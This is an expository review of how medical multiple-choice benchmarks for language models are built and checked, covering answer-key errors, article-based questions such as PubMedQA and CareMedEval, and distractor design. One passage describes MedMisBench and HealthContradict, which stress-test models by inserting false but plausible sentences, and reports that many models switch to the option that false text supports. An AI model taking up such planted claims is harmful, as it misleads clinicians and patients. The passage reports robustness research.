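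κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which judge and human agree, and pₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance, given how often each reports a flaw. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single judge on the benchmark questions, agreed with the human labels 82% of the time, with a κ of 0.53. On the educators' questions it agreed 86% of the time, but κ was only 0.33.

The second result is weaker than it looks, because flaws were so rare in the educators' questions that a judge that never reported one would have matched the human labels 93% of the time. A judge that is wrong 14% of the time will also make two or three mistakes per question, on average, when it checks 19 rules. BenchMarker uses the model that did best on each rule, which should reduce the errors, but its flaw counts for well-written exam questions are probably too high.

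Balepur and colleagues then audited up to 1,000 questions from each of twelve general benchmarks. Questions from student exams had far fewer writing flaws than questions from crowdworkers or programs. The average question broke 12% of the rules, or just over two, in MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. In HellaSwag, where a program wrote the wrong endings for everyday scenes, the average question broke more than 40%, or about eight. Tarrant and colleagues consider a question with two or more flaws unacceptable, so even the average MMLU question fails their standard. False alarms could account for much of MMLU's total, but the difference between the two benchmarks is too large for them to explain.

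Ten models averaged 75% on questions with two or more flaws and 83% on the others. Models did worse on the flawed questions in every benchmark that had both kinds, so the gap is not only due to some benchmarks being both harder and more carelessly written. Bad wording probably lowers scores, but difficult subjects may also be harder to write about clearly, and this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

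Dropping the flawed questions moved some models by up to two places in the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. When Balepur and colleagues dropped the same number of questions at random, no model moved more than one place. The new top three were within a point of each other, so these changes matter mainly to someone choosing between nearly equal models.

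BenchMarker's audit did not cover any dedicated medical dataset, so it does not provide a flaw rate for MedQA or MedMCQA. Its results do suggest that real exam questions have fewer writing flaws than questions written for a benchmark.

### How to check a question set

These audits suggest a procedure for maintaining a medical benchmark. Maintainers can first compare each question with its source, if the source still exists, and restore lost figures and text. They can then draw a random sample from the whole test, including questions that every model gets right.

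Two clinicians who know the medical practice of the country where the exam was set should then answer each sampled question separately, without seeing the key or any model's answer. At the 29 minutes per question that Recchia and colleagues' clinicians reported, two people would need a combined total of about 1,230 hours for all of MedQA's US test questions. A random sample of 300 would take about 290 hours, and probably less, because those clinicians had unusually hard questions. If 15 of the 300 turned out to be faulty, the estimated share of faulty questions in the whole test would be 5%, give or take about 2.5 percentage points.

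A third clinician must adjudicate when the answers conflict. Suppose each of the first two matches a correct key 90% of the time, independently of the other. If the adjudicator reviews every question on which either of them disagrees with the key, that will include 19% of the questions with correct keys. If both have to disagree, it will include only 1%, but a wrong key will go undetected whenever one of the clinicians makes the same mistake as the examiner. Reviewing every disagreement seems worth the extra work for a sample of 300. For a full test set, a model could choose which questions the clinicians see, as long as they also see some of the questions it approves.

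The adjudicator should also record what is wrong with each question, because the remedies differ. A wrong key needs correcting. A question with two defensible answers needs a better stem or should be removed. An outdated key was right when the examiners wrote it, so the maintainer can retire the question or add the date to the stem and ask what the guidance was then. This only works if the benchmark records each key's date and the guideline it was based on.

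Every correction should go into a new numbered version, with a public list of changes. Liu, Liu and Wright argue for this kind of version control because the websites that supplied MedQA's questions had corrected them and the benchmark had no way of picking up the changes. All models then need to be rescored on the same version, because corrections can change scores noticeably. Balepur and colleagues' ten models averaged 79% on MMLU and 81% on MMLU-Redux, a revision that corrects faulty keys and ambiguous questions. It is also wise to set the rules for removing questions before anyone sees how the removals change the ranking.

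Rewritten questions need the same checks as new ones. Balepur and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to fix the writing flaws in questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and gave it a list of each question's flaws. The share of questions with two or more flaws fell from 97% to 64%, but 56% of the rewritten questions had a new flaw.

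## Tying questions to a source article

A stand-alone exam question mostly tests what a model learned in training. A question about a scientific article can also test comprehension of the article, which is closer to what a doctor does when reading about a new trial. But this only works if the model needs the article to answer, and a question that comes with a long article can still be easy to answer without it.

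Dataset makers have tied questions to research abstracts with the conclusion removed, teaching articles that come with a quiz, and full research papers with an exam about them.

### Abstracts without their conclusions

PubMed is the main search engine for medical research. When Jin and colleagues built PubMedQA, about 760,000 articles in PubMed had a question as their title. Some 120,000 of these also had an abstract divided into labelled parts. The last part, the conclusion, usually answers the question in the title. Removing the conclusion leaves a question and the evidence for answering it.

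One title asks whether taking statins before heart bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) afterwards. The abstract reports atrial fibrillation in 16% of the patients on statins and 33% of the others (p = 0.005), and the answer key is "yes". In a sample of 200 questions, nearly all required reasoning about numbers like these. In about a fifth, the abstract gave the numbers without any phrase such as "significantly lower" to interpret them.

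Two medical students set the answer key for PubMedQA's 1,000 labelled questions. One read the whole abstract, and the other read it without the conclusion. The students discussed any question they disagreed on, and Jin and colleagues dropped it if the two still could not agree. On the 500 test questions, the student who saw the conclusions had chosen the final answer before any discussion 90.4% of the time, and the other student 78.0%. The 78.0% is usually cited as "human performance", but it comes from one person who helped set the key, so an outsider might well score lower.

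Jin and colleagues estimate that as few as 1% of the answer keys are wrong. If the two students made mistakes independently, both would be wrong on about 2% of the questions (0.22 × 0.096). With two wrong answers available, they would pick the same one about half the time, which gives the 1% estimate. But an abstract that misled one student could easily have misled the other, so the true figure is probably higher.

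A "yes" in the answer key also means only that the source study points to yes. The bypass study had about 200 patients. In 2016, a trial with more than 1,900 found that a statin did not prevent atrial fibrillation after heart surgery. A model that answers "no" based on the later trial would be marked wrong on PubMedQA despite being medically correct. The prompt should therefore ask what the abstract supports.

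Recent models score only slightly higher than the student. In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which scored 78.2%, and Jev, a model that picks from fixed options without writing any text, which scored 78.4%. Always answering "yes" would score about 55%. Both models did poorly on the 55 of 500 questions whose correct answer is "maybe". GPT-6 Sol answered 14 of these correctly and Jev 15. Without them, GPT-6 Sol's score would be about 85%.

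This may have more to do with the label than with the models. Jin and colleagues used "maybe" when a paper found that the answer depends on conditions, or when the title asked about several things and the answer was yes for only some of them. Sensible readers could easily disagree about when a condition matters enough to change a "yes" to a "maybe".

Some researchers leave out the abstract as well. *From Retrieval to Generation* (2025) uses a version marked PubMedQA*, in which the average question is 24 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). That is enough for the title but not the abstract, which averages about 240 words. A model then has to find the evidence itself or answer from memory. This is a different test, so anyone comparing two PubMedQA scores should check which version each comes from.

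### Teaching articles with a quiz

Doctors in Germany must earn 250 points of continuing medical education every five years. One way to earn points is to read a teaching article in a medical journal and pass a short multiple-choice quiz on it, typically with at least 70% correct. This is convenient for benchmark makers because the publisher supplies the article, questions and answer key together.

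Özmen, Burisch and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in German Continuing Medical Education Assessments*, describe a planned experiment with such quizzes. They are concerned that a doctor can cheat by giving the article to a chatbot and collecting the points, and they want to know whether publishers could prevent this by changing the file format. They chose 18 expired articles from three publishers and six specialties, and prepared each as four kinds of PDF: an ordinary searchable file, one that blocks copying, one that contains only images of the pages, and one that draws every letter as a shape. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-4 and Gemini 3 would each take every quiz three times in every format, for a total of 864 runs. The protocol, published in July 2026, contains no results because the team had not collected any data when they submitted it.

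The plan suits a study of cheating, but it has no condition in which a model gets the questions without the article. Teaching articles mostly summarise established medicine, so a model's training data will contain much of the same material from other sources. Özmen and colleagues put the probability of passing by guesswork at 0.086%, which is the chance of getting at least seven out of ten five-option questions right. A model given only the questions would surely do far better than that. Testing the models on the questions alone would take 216 more runs and would measure how much the article contributes.

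The publishers gave permission for this study only, and Özmen and colleagues will not release the articles, questions or answer keys, so other researchers will not be able to reuse them.

### A research paper with an exam: CareMedEval

A research paper reports something new, so general knowledge should help less with questions about it. In their sixth year, French medical students take an exam based on such papers, the *lecture critique d'articles* (critical reading of articles). *Comment aborder l'épreuve de LCA aux EDN* (Remillieux, 2022) presents two teachers' advice for candidates. Candidates have three hours for two papers in English, at least one of which is a clinical trial. Each paper has 13 to 15 questions, which candidates must answer in order without going back.

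CareMedEval contains 534 questions of this kind about 37 papers published between 2007 and 2023. Bonzi and colleagues took some of the questions from official past exams and others from mock exams by the national college of therapeutics teachers, which has a committee to check that its mock exams resemble the official ones.

The mock exams came with corrections. For 204 questions, the dataset includes an expert's explanation of why the options are right or wrong. The official exams had no published keys, so Bonzi and colleagues worked out the answers with the help of a general practitioner. These answers are a weak point because the main score requires every option to match the key. A person who judges each option correctly 97% of the time will get all five right only 86% of the time (0.97⁵).

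The maintainers can now check these keys fairly easily against *Lecture critique d'un article médical* (Devilliers and Favory, 2025), which collects the past papers from 2009 to 2024, with corrections by teachers who took part in marking the exam. The college adapted the papers to the multiple-response format for this book, so some questions may differ from the ones in CareMedEval. Where the questions match, the maintainers could recheck any answers on which the two keys disagree.

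Each question also has one or more labels for the skills it requires:

| Label | What the candidate must do | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Identify the type of study | 105 |
| Statistics | Understand and interpret the numbers | 239 |
| Methodology | Know how researchers should run a study | 219 |
| Limitations | Find biases and weaknesses | 132 |
| Applicability | Judge what the results mean for patients | 115 |

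One person with a background in general practice assigned all the labels. A second annotator might well have chosen different labels, particularly when deciding between methodology and limitations.

Every question record has an identifier for its source article, a link to the article, and the dates of the article and the exam, so a program can supply the right article or withhold it. The articles are in English and the questions and options are in French, as in the real exam. A model could interpret the trial correctly and still lose a mark because it misreads a French statistical term. Bonzi and colleagues also provide a machine translation of the questions into English, which they call preliminary.

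The models received less material than the students. A program extracted the text from the PDFs, and the team repaired the formatting by hand. This process lost the figures, about 123 across the 37 papers, and Bonzi and colleagues say that their tests also left out the tables. Some questions refer to a figure or depend on one. A student can see on a survival curve when two groups of patients begin to diverge, but a model that receives only the text may lack that information. Some of the models' errors are therefore due to missing material, as with the MedQA questions that had lost their scans.

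### How models scored on CareMedEval

The *exact match ratio* is the share of questions for which a model selects exactly the options in the answer key. When models had the full article but did not reason step by step first, GPT-4.1 scored highest, at 0.49. Qwen3-32B, which anyone can download, was second with 0.37, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.25. Choosing one to three options at random scored 0.03.

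GPT-4.1 scored 0.79 on FrenchMedMCQA, the pharmacy questions without articles, which is higher than its score on CareMedEval. Question format probably explains part of the gap, because models generally do better on questions with a single correct option, and these make up 35% of the pharmacy questions but 19% of CareMedEval. The gap alone is therefore not enough to conclude that critical reading is much harder for a model than pharmacy.

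Models with extra medical training had no clear advantage. MedGemma scored 0.28, and Gemma 3, the general model it comes from, scored 0.27. II-Medical-8B scored 0.13, significantly lower than the general model Qwen3-8B, which scored 0.19.

Models did best on questions about design and methodology, and worst on those about limitations. One sentence of a paper is often enough to establish that the study was a randomised trial. The study's weaknesses may not appear in the text, since researchers do not always notice or want to mention them. Scores on statistics questions were also low, but the missing figures and tables make that result hard to interpret.

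Reasoning before answering helped every model that Bonzi and colleagues tested. They ran GPT-4.1 and the Qwen3 models with and without reasoning, and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models at low and high reasoning effort.

| Model | Exact match, no or low reasoning | Exact match, with or high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.46 | 0.54 |
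| GPT-4.1 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

According to the paper's abstract, models "fail to exceed" 0.5 even with reasoning, but the last two rows contradict this. The version that Bonzi and colleagues published in May 2026 has the same sentence. Soon afterwards, Bonzi, Guiggi and colleagues corrected it to "rarely exceed" in *CareMedEval*, a two-page summary for a French conference.

The two highest-scoring models also reached 0.71 under a version of the exam's own partial-credit marking scheme, just above the 0.70 that students need. All the models in the table date from 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are much stronger, so 0.54 is not the current limit of what AI can do on this exam.

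### What happens without the article

Bonzi and colleagues also asked the models the questions with only the abstract and with no text at all, a method called *context ablation*. Scores fell slightly with the abstract alone. The small drop is not very surprising, since the abstracts average 1,019 tokens, nearly a fifth of the length of the full text. Without any text, the models lost between 5 and 15 points.

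If GPT-4.1 lost at most 15 points from its 0.49, it still scored at least 0.34 without the article. That is over two-thirds of its score with the article and more than ten times what random choices would earn. This suggests that fewer questions require the article than Bonzi and colleagues claim. They read the loss as evidence of how important the article is, and write that the vast majority of the questions require it.

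General knowledge can help a lot in answering these questions. Remillieux's article advises students to strike out options that could not be true of any study before going back to the text. One example is an option stating that the researchers accounted for every possible confounding factor. Another states that the per-protocol analysis, which covers only patients who followed the treatment plan, included more patients than the intention-to-treat analysis, which covers everyone assigned to a treatment. Striking out two of five options reduces the possible answer combinations from 31 to 7, so a blind guess succeeds 14% of the time.

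Some questions can be answered without the article. One from a 2019 mock exam is about the publication of "this negative trial", meaning one that found no benefit. The options marked correct are that such publication is rare, because most negative trials go unpublished, and that it will make the trial easier to include in a systematic review. Anyone who has learned about publication bias can answer without knowing which drug the trial tested. Yet the question is labelled with limitations and applicability, the two skills that Bonzi and colleagues say require reasoning from the context.

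A model may also have memorized the paper, since all 37 are publicly available and may well have been in the training data. A third possibility is that the wording of the options gives the answer away. A model that makes little use of the article when it has it will also lose little accuracy without it. The overall loss in accuracy does not show which of these explanations apply.

It also hides changes in both directions. Let *b* be the share of questions that a model gets right only with the article, and *c* the share it gets right only without it. Then

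loss = b − c

A loss of 10 points on CareMedEval is a net loss of 53 questions. The model might have needed the article for 53 questions and done equally well on the rest without it, or it might have needed the article for 90 and been misled by it on 37. Bonzi and colleagues found some questions that models answered better without the article. One is about why a trial's safety board re-examined the number of patients the trial needed. The usual reason is that fewer patients than expected have had the outcome under study. A model without the article might give the usual reason, while a model with it has to find the relevant sentence in several pages. Reporting *b* and *c* separately would be easy and much more informative than reporting only the difference.

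Exact-match scoring can also make a question seem more dependent on its article than it is. If general knowledge settles four of the five options and only the fifth depends on the article, the whole question will look as if it requires the article. Scoring each option separately in the ablation would show that only one option does.

Another useful control is to supply the wrong text. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) compares answers given with no abstract, the correct abstract, a random abstract, and up to three abstracts from a PubMed search that excluded the original. If a random abstract helps as much as the correct one, the model is not getting the answer from the text. The model had already missed these questions without context, so some answers would become correct on a second try by luck. The study measures how many by repeating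 the no-context condition on the same questions.

The published ablation appears, from its scores, to have tested models without step-by-step reasoning. It would be worth repeating with reasoning, because a model that works through a paper carefully may depend on the article more. Reasoning also raised Qwen3-8B's score by 16 points, more than any model lost when the article was missing.

### Asking people who have not read the paper

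CareMedEval labels whether a question requires its article, but only for 16 questions. Bonzi and colleagues assigned these labels by checking whether models could answer with and without the text, so the labels cannot independently confirm that the ablation measures what it is supposed to. If models remembered a paper well enough to answer a question about it, the question would be labelled as not needing the article, even if no reader could answer it without the text.

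People could settle this better than language models, because few of them will have memorised the papers. A reasonable test would use 12 of the 37 papers, with about 170 questions in total. For each paper, ten readers would answer the questions without the paper and ten others would answer them with it. If each reader needed half an hour per set of questions without the paper, or an hour and a quarter with it, the test would take about 210 hours in total.

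French-speaking doctors who trained in Belgium, Switzerland or Quebec would be a safer choice of reader than French medical students, who practise on these past papers and may know the answers. Each reader should also report whether they recognised the study.

If five or more of the ten readers without the article choose exactly the right options, the question almost certainly does not require it. This would happen less than 1% of the time even if every reader could rule out two options and guessed among the rest. If these readers nearly always miss a question that a model gets right without the text, there is a serious possibility that the model memorized the paper or used cues that the readers overlooked. The model could also just be better at research methods than a typical doctor, so the group should include a few epidemiologists.

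PubMedQA offers a small precedent. One student had the conclusions and the other did not, and their scores differed by 12.4 points. The conclusions probably explain most of that difference, but with only one student in each condition, some of it could be because one was better at the task.

### Writing a question that needs the paper

One of CareMedEval's papers reports a Norwegian study of coffee and oral clefts, gaps in a baby's lip or palate. The researchers asked 573 mothers of affected babies and 763 other mothers what they had drunk in early pregnancy. An examiner might write this question about it:

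> The mothers in this case-control study reported their coffee drinking after the birth. Which bias does this make possible?
>
> A. Lead-time bias
> B. Publication bias
> C. Recall bias
> D. Spectrum bias

The correct answer is C, because mothers of affected babies may search their memories harder. The question is fair for a student, but the stem contains everything needed to answer it, whatever drink and disease the paper is about.

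Changing the stem to "Which bias affects this study?" would not help much, because recall bias is the standard worry about case-control studies. A better approach is to ask about something the researchers found, and to offer only findings that would all make sense:

> Women who drank coffee were more likely to have a baby with a cleft lip. Which other finding suggests that caffeine was not the reason?
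>
> A. Women who drank caffeinated soft drinks had a lower risk.
> B. Women who drank only decaffeinated coffee had the same raised risk.
> C. Women who drank tea had a lower risk.
> D. The link with coffee disappeared among women who did not smoke.

Each of the four options would count against caffeine if it were true, so a candidate cannot eliminate any of them by logic alone. The correct answer is C, because in the paper women who drank at least three cups of tea a day had roughly half the odds of having a baby with a cleft lip. The other options are wrong because soft drinks were associated with a slightly higher risk, only five women drank nothing but decaffeinated coffee, and the association with coffee persisted among non-smokers. The question still tests reasoning, because the candidate has to see why a finding about tea matters for a claim about caffeine.

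The abstract mentions the result for tea, so this question would distinguish readers who had seen some of the paper from those who had seen none, but answering it would not require the full paper. To make the full paper necessary, the examiner could ask what the researchers found among non-smokers alone, which the abstract leaves out.

This kind of rewriting keeps general knowledge from helping, but a model that saw the paper in training may still remember that it reported good results for tea. Possible remedies are to write questions about papers published after the model's training ended or to change the paper itself.

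### Changing the text instead of removing it

If a researcher edits the Norwegian paper to swap the results for tea and soft drinks, the correct answer to the second question becomes A. A model that reads the supplied text will choose A, while one that relies on memory, or on a belief that tea is healthy, will probably still choose C. This is a more informative test than removing the article, because the two explanations predict different answers.

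Altering the article is also laborious. The editor has to change the abstract, the results, the tables and the part of the discussion that tries to explain the tea finding, or the paper will contradict itself. The altered copy needs a clear label so that nobody mistakes it for real research.

The largest test of this general kind in medicine adds false text to questions that have no article. For *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) took 10,932 questions from five datasets, including MedQA and MedMCQA, and had a model write a false but plausible sentence supporting each wrong option, such as one citing an invented guideline threshold. The main test gives a model the question with one of these sentences. The right answer stays the same, so the model should ignore the sentence.

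Across 11 model set-ups, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Of the answers that had been correct, 51.5% became wrong, and most of those changed to the option that the false sentence supported. When the false sentence came from a supposed guideline or hospital document, 69.5% of the correct answers became wrong, compared with 18.5% when it came from a patient.

A model's accuracy on the unaltered questions was a poor predictor of how often it changed correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, set to reason at length, had the highest accuracy on the unaltered questions (83.5%) but changed 65.0% of its correct answers. GPT-5.4 scored 81.3% and changed 36.1%. More reasoning made GPT-5.4 slightly less likely to change a correct answer and Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly more likely.

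Some of the changed answers may have been reasonable. A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed 89 of the altered questions and judged the original answer still correct in 84.3% of them. In the others, the added sentence may have put that answer in doubt. These questions are too few to explain a fall of 33 points, but they mean that a perfect model would not score 100%.

Zhou and colleagues also gave the models a true sentence for the right option along with false ones for all the others. Average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as with no added text. As in the ablation, two opposite changes nearly cancelled out: 18.7% of the correct answers became wrong, and a similar number of wrong answers became correct, presumably because the true sentence helped.

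*HealthContradict* (2025) is less reassuring about mixed evidence. It compares models' answers to health questions with no document, a correct one, an incorrect one, and both together. Meditron3-8B, a small medical model, scored about 82% with no document, 91% with a correct one and 61% with an incorrect one. Every model did worse with both documents than with none. These models may have been less able to judge between conflicting claims than the larger models in MedMisBench.

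Giving a model a misleading text shows whether it judges what it reads or merely accepts it, whereas removing the article only shows whether the text helps. This matters because doctors will give models patients' messages, old notes and web pages, some of which will be wrong. A warning that the added information might be false reduced the share of changed answers by only 10 to 14 percentage points. Letting Gemini 3.1 Pro search the web was more effective, reducing the share of its correct answers that became wrong from 81.5% to 16.1% on a set of very hard questions. A smaller Gemini model changed 40.7% of its correct answers even with search.

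A model should follow the supplied text when answering questions about an edited research paper, but reject it when the text is a false sentence added to mislead. A model that always followed the text would score perfectly on the edited coffee paper and very badly on MedMisBench, and one that always relied on its own knowledge would do the reverse. The instructions therefore have to make the task clear. "According to this article, which drink went with a lower risk?" has one correct answer whether or not the article is true, whereas "Should this patient stop drinking coffee?" requires the model to judge how far to rely on the article.

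## How wrong options are written

The tea question about the Norwegian coffee study is hard to answer without the paper because each of its wrong options could have been true. Most wrong options in medical exams are much weaker. In three counts of real exams, between a third and two-thirds of the wrong options were chosen by hardly any candidates.

### What a distractor has to do

A distractor should attract candidates who hold a particular misconception, but an expert should be able to see that it is wrong. Suppose a healthy 25-year-old has had a cold for four days and their mucus has turned green. The examiner asks what the doctor should prescribe, and the correct answer is "No antibiotic". "Amoxicillin" is a good distractor because many people believe that green mucus means a bacterial infection. "Insulin" is just as wrong, but no common mistake leads to it, so even a weak candidate will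 cross it out.

Educators usually call a distractor *functioning* if at least 5% of candidates choose it. Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed (2009), in *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions*, also require weak students to choose it more often than strong ones. They examined 514 four-option questions from a nursing programme in Hong Kong. Only 52% of the distractors functioned, and 10% were never chosen. All three distractors functioned in 14% of the questions.

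Teachers wrote those tests for their own classes, some with only 73 students, so a distractor could count as functioning if just four students chose it. But professional exams do no better by the 5% rule. *Rarely selected distractors in high stakes medical multiple-choice examinations* (Rogausch, Hofer and Krebs, 2010) analysed 737 five-option questions from the Swiss federal exams for graduating doctors, each answered by more than 600 candidates. It found that 68% of the distractors were each chosen by fewer than 5% of candidates, and only 2.8% of the questions had four functioning distractors.

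Rogausch and colleagues think the 5% rule is too strict for well-prepared candidates. Usually no more than 5% of candidates fail the Swiss exams, so a distractor that only 3% choose may still identify the weak ones. With a threshold of 1%, about 30% of the questions had four functioning distractors. Even distractors chosen by fewer than 1% of candidates tended to attract weak ones, who typically scored 7.6 points below the median.

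Most medical benchmarks don't include candidates' answers, so there is no way to count how many candidates chose each wrong option. The Polish specialist exams have these answers, but language models may not choose the same wrong options as doctors.

### How many options are worth having

Research on human candidates usually supports using three options per question. Tarrant and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 80 years of studies that found three options best in most settings. A fourth or fifth option rarely attracts anyone, and candidates could use the time spent reading it to answer more questions.

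In *An investigation into the optimal number of distractors in single-best answer exams*, Kilgour and Tayyaba (2015) simulated reducing 480 questions from Cardiff University's medical school from five options to three. The original questions had an average of 1.82 functioning distractors. Kilgour and Tayyaba removed the two least useful distractors from each question and randomly reassigned the students who had chosen them to the remaining options. The average mark rose from 68% to 71%. Reliability, a measure of how consistently an exam ranks candidates, stayed at 0.81 out of 1.

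The result depends on what students who chose a removed distractor would have chosen instead. Besides reassigning their answers at random, Rogausch and colleagues tried the opposite extreme, in which all of these students switched to the right answer. Under that assumption, cutting the Swiss internal medicine paper to three options lowered its reliability from 0.74 to 0.62, compared with 0.71 under random reassignment. The true figure is presumably between 0.62 and 0.71.

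The argument about reading time does not apply to language models, which do not get tired or run out of exam time. The main reason to give them more options is to make guessing harder. If a model knows the answers to a share *p* of the questions and guesses evenly among *k* options on the rest, its expected score is

score = p + (1 − p)/k

| Share known (p) | 2 options | 4 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
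| 0.50 | 75% | 62.5% | 55% |
| 0.80 | 90% | 85% | 82% |
| 0.95 | 97.5% | 96.3% | 95.5% |

Here *k* should be the number of options the model cannot rule out, which may be far fewer than the number on the page. Of the 104 students who answered Kilgour and Tayyaba's question about guessing, 62 said they often guess between the last two options, and only four said they often guess among all five. A model that answers 80% of the questions correctly without guessing, and can always narrow the rest to two options, will score 90%, even if every question has ten options.

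The last row matters most for today's best models. For a model that knows 95% of the answers, going from four options to ten should lower the score by less than one point. If the score falls by ten points, fewer lucky guesses cannot be the main reason.

### Starting from known mistakes

Tarrant and colleagues recommend that each wrong option reflect a common misconception. Experienced teachers know many such misconceptions from their students. An examiner can also first ask the question without options and then use the most frequent wrong answers as the wrong options.

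People's past answers to a question can also help in choosing its distractors. For MedXpertQA, Zuo and colleagues obtained the answers of people who had practised on the original questions, often at least 500 per question, and removed distractors that few of them had chosen. Most question writers do not have such data and must rely on their own judgement.

Rogausch and colleagues tested that judgement by showing 37 clinicians internal medicine questions with the correct answer marked and asking which wrong option candidates would find easiest to reject. Some questions had only one or two distractors that fewer than 1% of candidates had chosen. On these questions, the average clinician picked such a distractor 52% of the time, and the group's majority choice was one 64% of the time. Picking at random would succeed 25% to 50% of the time, so clinicians can recognise weak distractors, but not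 reliably.

### Sampling related medical terms

A program can produce distractors with little effort by searching for terms related to the key. *Generating multiple-choice questions for medical question answering with distractors and cue-masking* (Sileo, Uma and Moens, 2023) builds the training set WikiMedQA this way. Each question is a paragraph from an online medical encyclopedia, the key is the title of the page it came from, and the distractors are the titles of other pages.

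Some Wikipedia pages list *differential diagnoses*, the conditions that doctors need to distinguish from the one on the page. Bronchitis, for example, is a differential diagnosis of the common cold. Sileo and colleagues used these as distractors where they could. To find more, they trained a search model on MedMCQA to retrieve wrong options when given the right one. When they tested it on diseases with known differential diagnoses, 11% of its top three suggestions were on the disease's list, compared with less than 0.2% for random choices. The others may also have been good distractors, so 11% probably understates the model's usefulness.

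The paragraph often contains the name of the disease, which the program has to hide. But hiding only the words in the key creates a new clue. If the options include "viral pneumonia" and "bacterial pneumonia", and "bacterial" is still visible in the paragraph, a model can learn that bacterial pneumonia must be wrong, since the program would otherwise have hidden the word. Sileo and colleagues address this with *probability-matching cue masking*, which hides a word with probability 1/n, where n is the number of options containing it. It always hides a word found in only one option, whether or not that option is the key, and hides a word found in four options a quarter of the time.

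Training on WikiMedQA raised a small model's MedQA score from 40.6% to 45.7%. This suggests the questions are useful for training, but it doesn't show that every distractor was wrong. Each encyclopedia page covers a different subject, so a distractor taken from another page's title is unlikely to be a synonym of the correct answer. Sileo and colleagues also tried having a language model write the distractors, but found the results unconvincing.

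*Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025) combines the two approaches. It uses a knowledge graph, a network of medical terms and the relations between them, to find chains of reasoning that lead to a wrong answer. A language model then turns these chains into distractors. The prompt specifies that each distractor must be strictly incorrect and highly misleading, but someone still has to check that it is.

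### Drafting with a model and reviewing with a specialist

Language models can write distractors that are also correct answers, or that are too easy to rule out. *Large language models for generating medical examinations* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a question about which artery is not part of the circle of Willis, a ring of arteries at the base of the brain. Two of the options, the vertebral artery and the superior cerebellar artery, are correct, and many anatomists would also exclude a third, the middle cerebral artery, from the circle. A second question asks for a typical feature of melanoma and offers uniform colour, smooth borders, symmetry and irregular pigmentation. The first three describe a harmless mole, and a specialist judged the question too simple for an exam.

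When GPT-4 wrote 50 USMLE-style questions for *QUEST-AI* (Bedi, Fleming and colleagues, 2024), the most common fault was having more than one right answer. Three physicians reviewed the questions, and 18 were rejected by at least one of them, nine for this reason. The researchers also had five other models answer the questions, and flagged any question on which at least one model disagreed with GPT-4's key. This caught 15 of the 18 faulty questions, but also flagged 10 sound ones. The physicians needed only about three minutes per question, so it seems worth having them check every question, not just the flagged ones.

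One radiology set, with 104 questions and three distractors each, had this kind of full review. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 drafted the distractors, and a board-certified radiologist reviewed and finalised them. The models had no part in setting the answer key. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reused the set.

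Three radiologists also rated how much harm each wrong option could do to a patient, in this set and in another 65 questions. They rated the harm as moderate or high 72% of the time. Harm ratings would be useful in a benchmark because choosing a dangerous treatment is worse than choosing a slightly inferior test. But the radiologists' agreement was almost exactly what chance would produce (κ = 0.02), so the ratings are not yet reliable enough to use in scoring.

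Specialists may also approve distractors that no candidate chooses. Anschuetz, Stricker and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented versus expert-authored multiple-choice questions*, tested this in the Swiss national exam in gynaecology and obstetrics. GPT-4o drafted 90 questions, of which 45 were good enough to send to the exam's review board. The board, which did not know who had written each question, approved 23 of them, and 12 appeared in the exam alongside 14 new questions by specialists and 94 older ones. The examiners later removed five of the older questions because of problems with content or form, leaving 89 in the results.

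The 304 candidates correctly answered 84.7% of the GPT-4o questions, 73.5% of the specialists' new questions and 69.4% of the old ones. Among candidates for the final specialist exam, six of the 11 single-best-answer questions from GPT-4o had no functioning distractor, compared with two of the specialists' 11 new questions and five of the 56 old ones.

The old questions had an unfair advantage, because the examiners had already seen their statistics and revised any that caused concern. The specialists' new questions are a better comparison, but six out of 11 against two out of 11 is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. The reviewers may also have rejected some of GPT-4o's harder questions as ambiguous. Still, the review did not make GPT-4o's questions as difficult as the others. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may write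 better distractors.

### Expanding to ten options

Some benchmark makers keep existing questions and add more wrong options. The best-known example is MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general exam collection MMLU that includes health questions. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) removed 5,886 questions that most of eight small models could answer and added new science problems. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote six extra options for each question. Gemini 1.5 Pro looked for supposedly wrong options that were correct, and human experts decided which to remove. They recorded 1,953 such cases in the questions from MMLU alone. In the finished benchmark, 83% of the questions have ten options.

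The review apparently missed many faults. Balepur and colleagues ran BenchMarker's language-model judges on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro. The judges flagged implausible distractors in 7% of MMLU questions and 17% of MMLU-Pro questions, and distractors that are also correct in 10% and 22%. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The correct answer is "zero", but GPT-4 Turbo had added the distractor "does not change", which means the same thing.

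The added distractors may be no worse individually than the old ones. An MMLU question has three distractors, and an MMLU-Pro question has about 8.5 on average. If each distractor were as likely to be faulty as before, independently of the others, the 7% would become about 19% and the 10% about 26%. The judges' figures are slightly lower than these. But one extra correct option makes a question faulty however good the other distractors are, so a longer list needs more careful checking.

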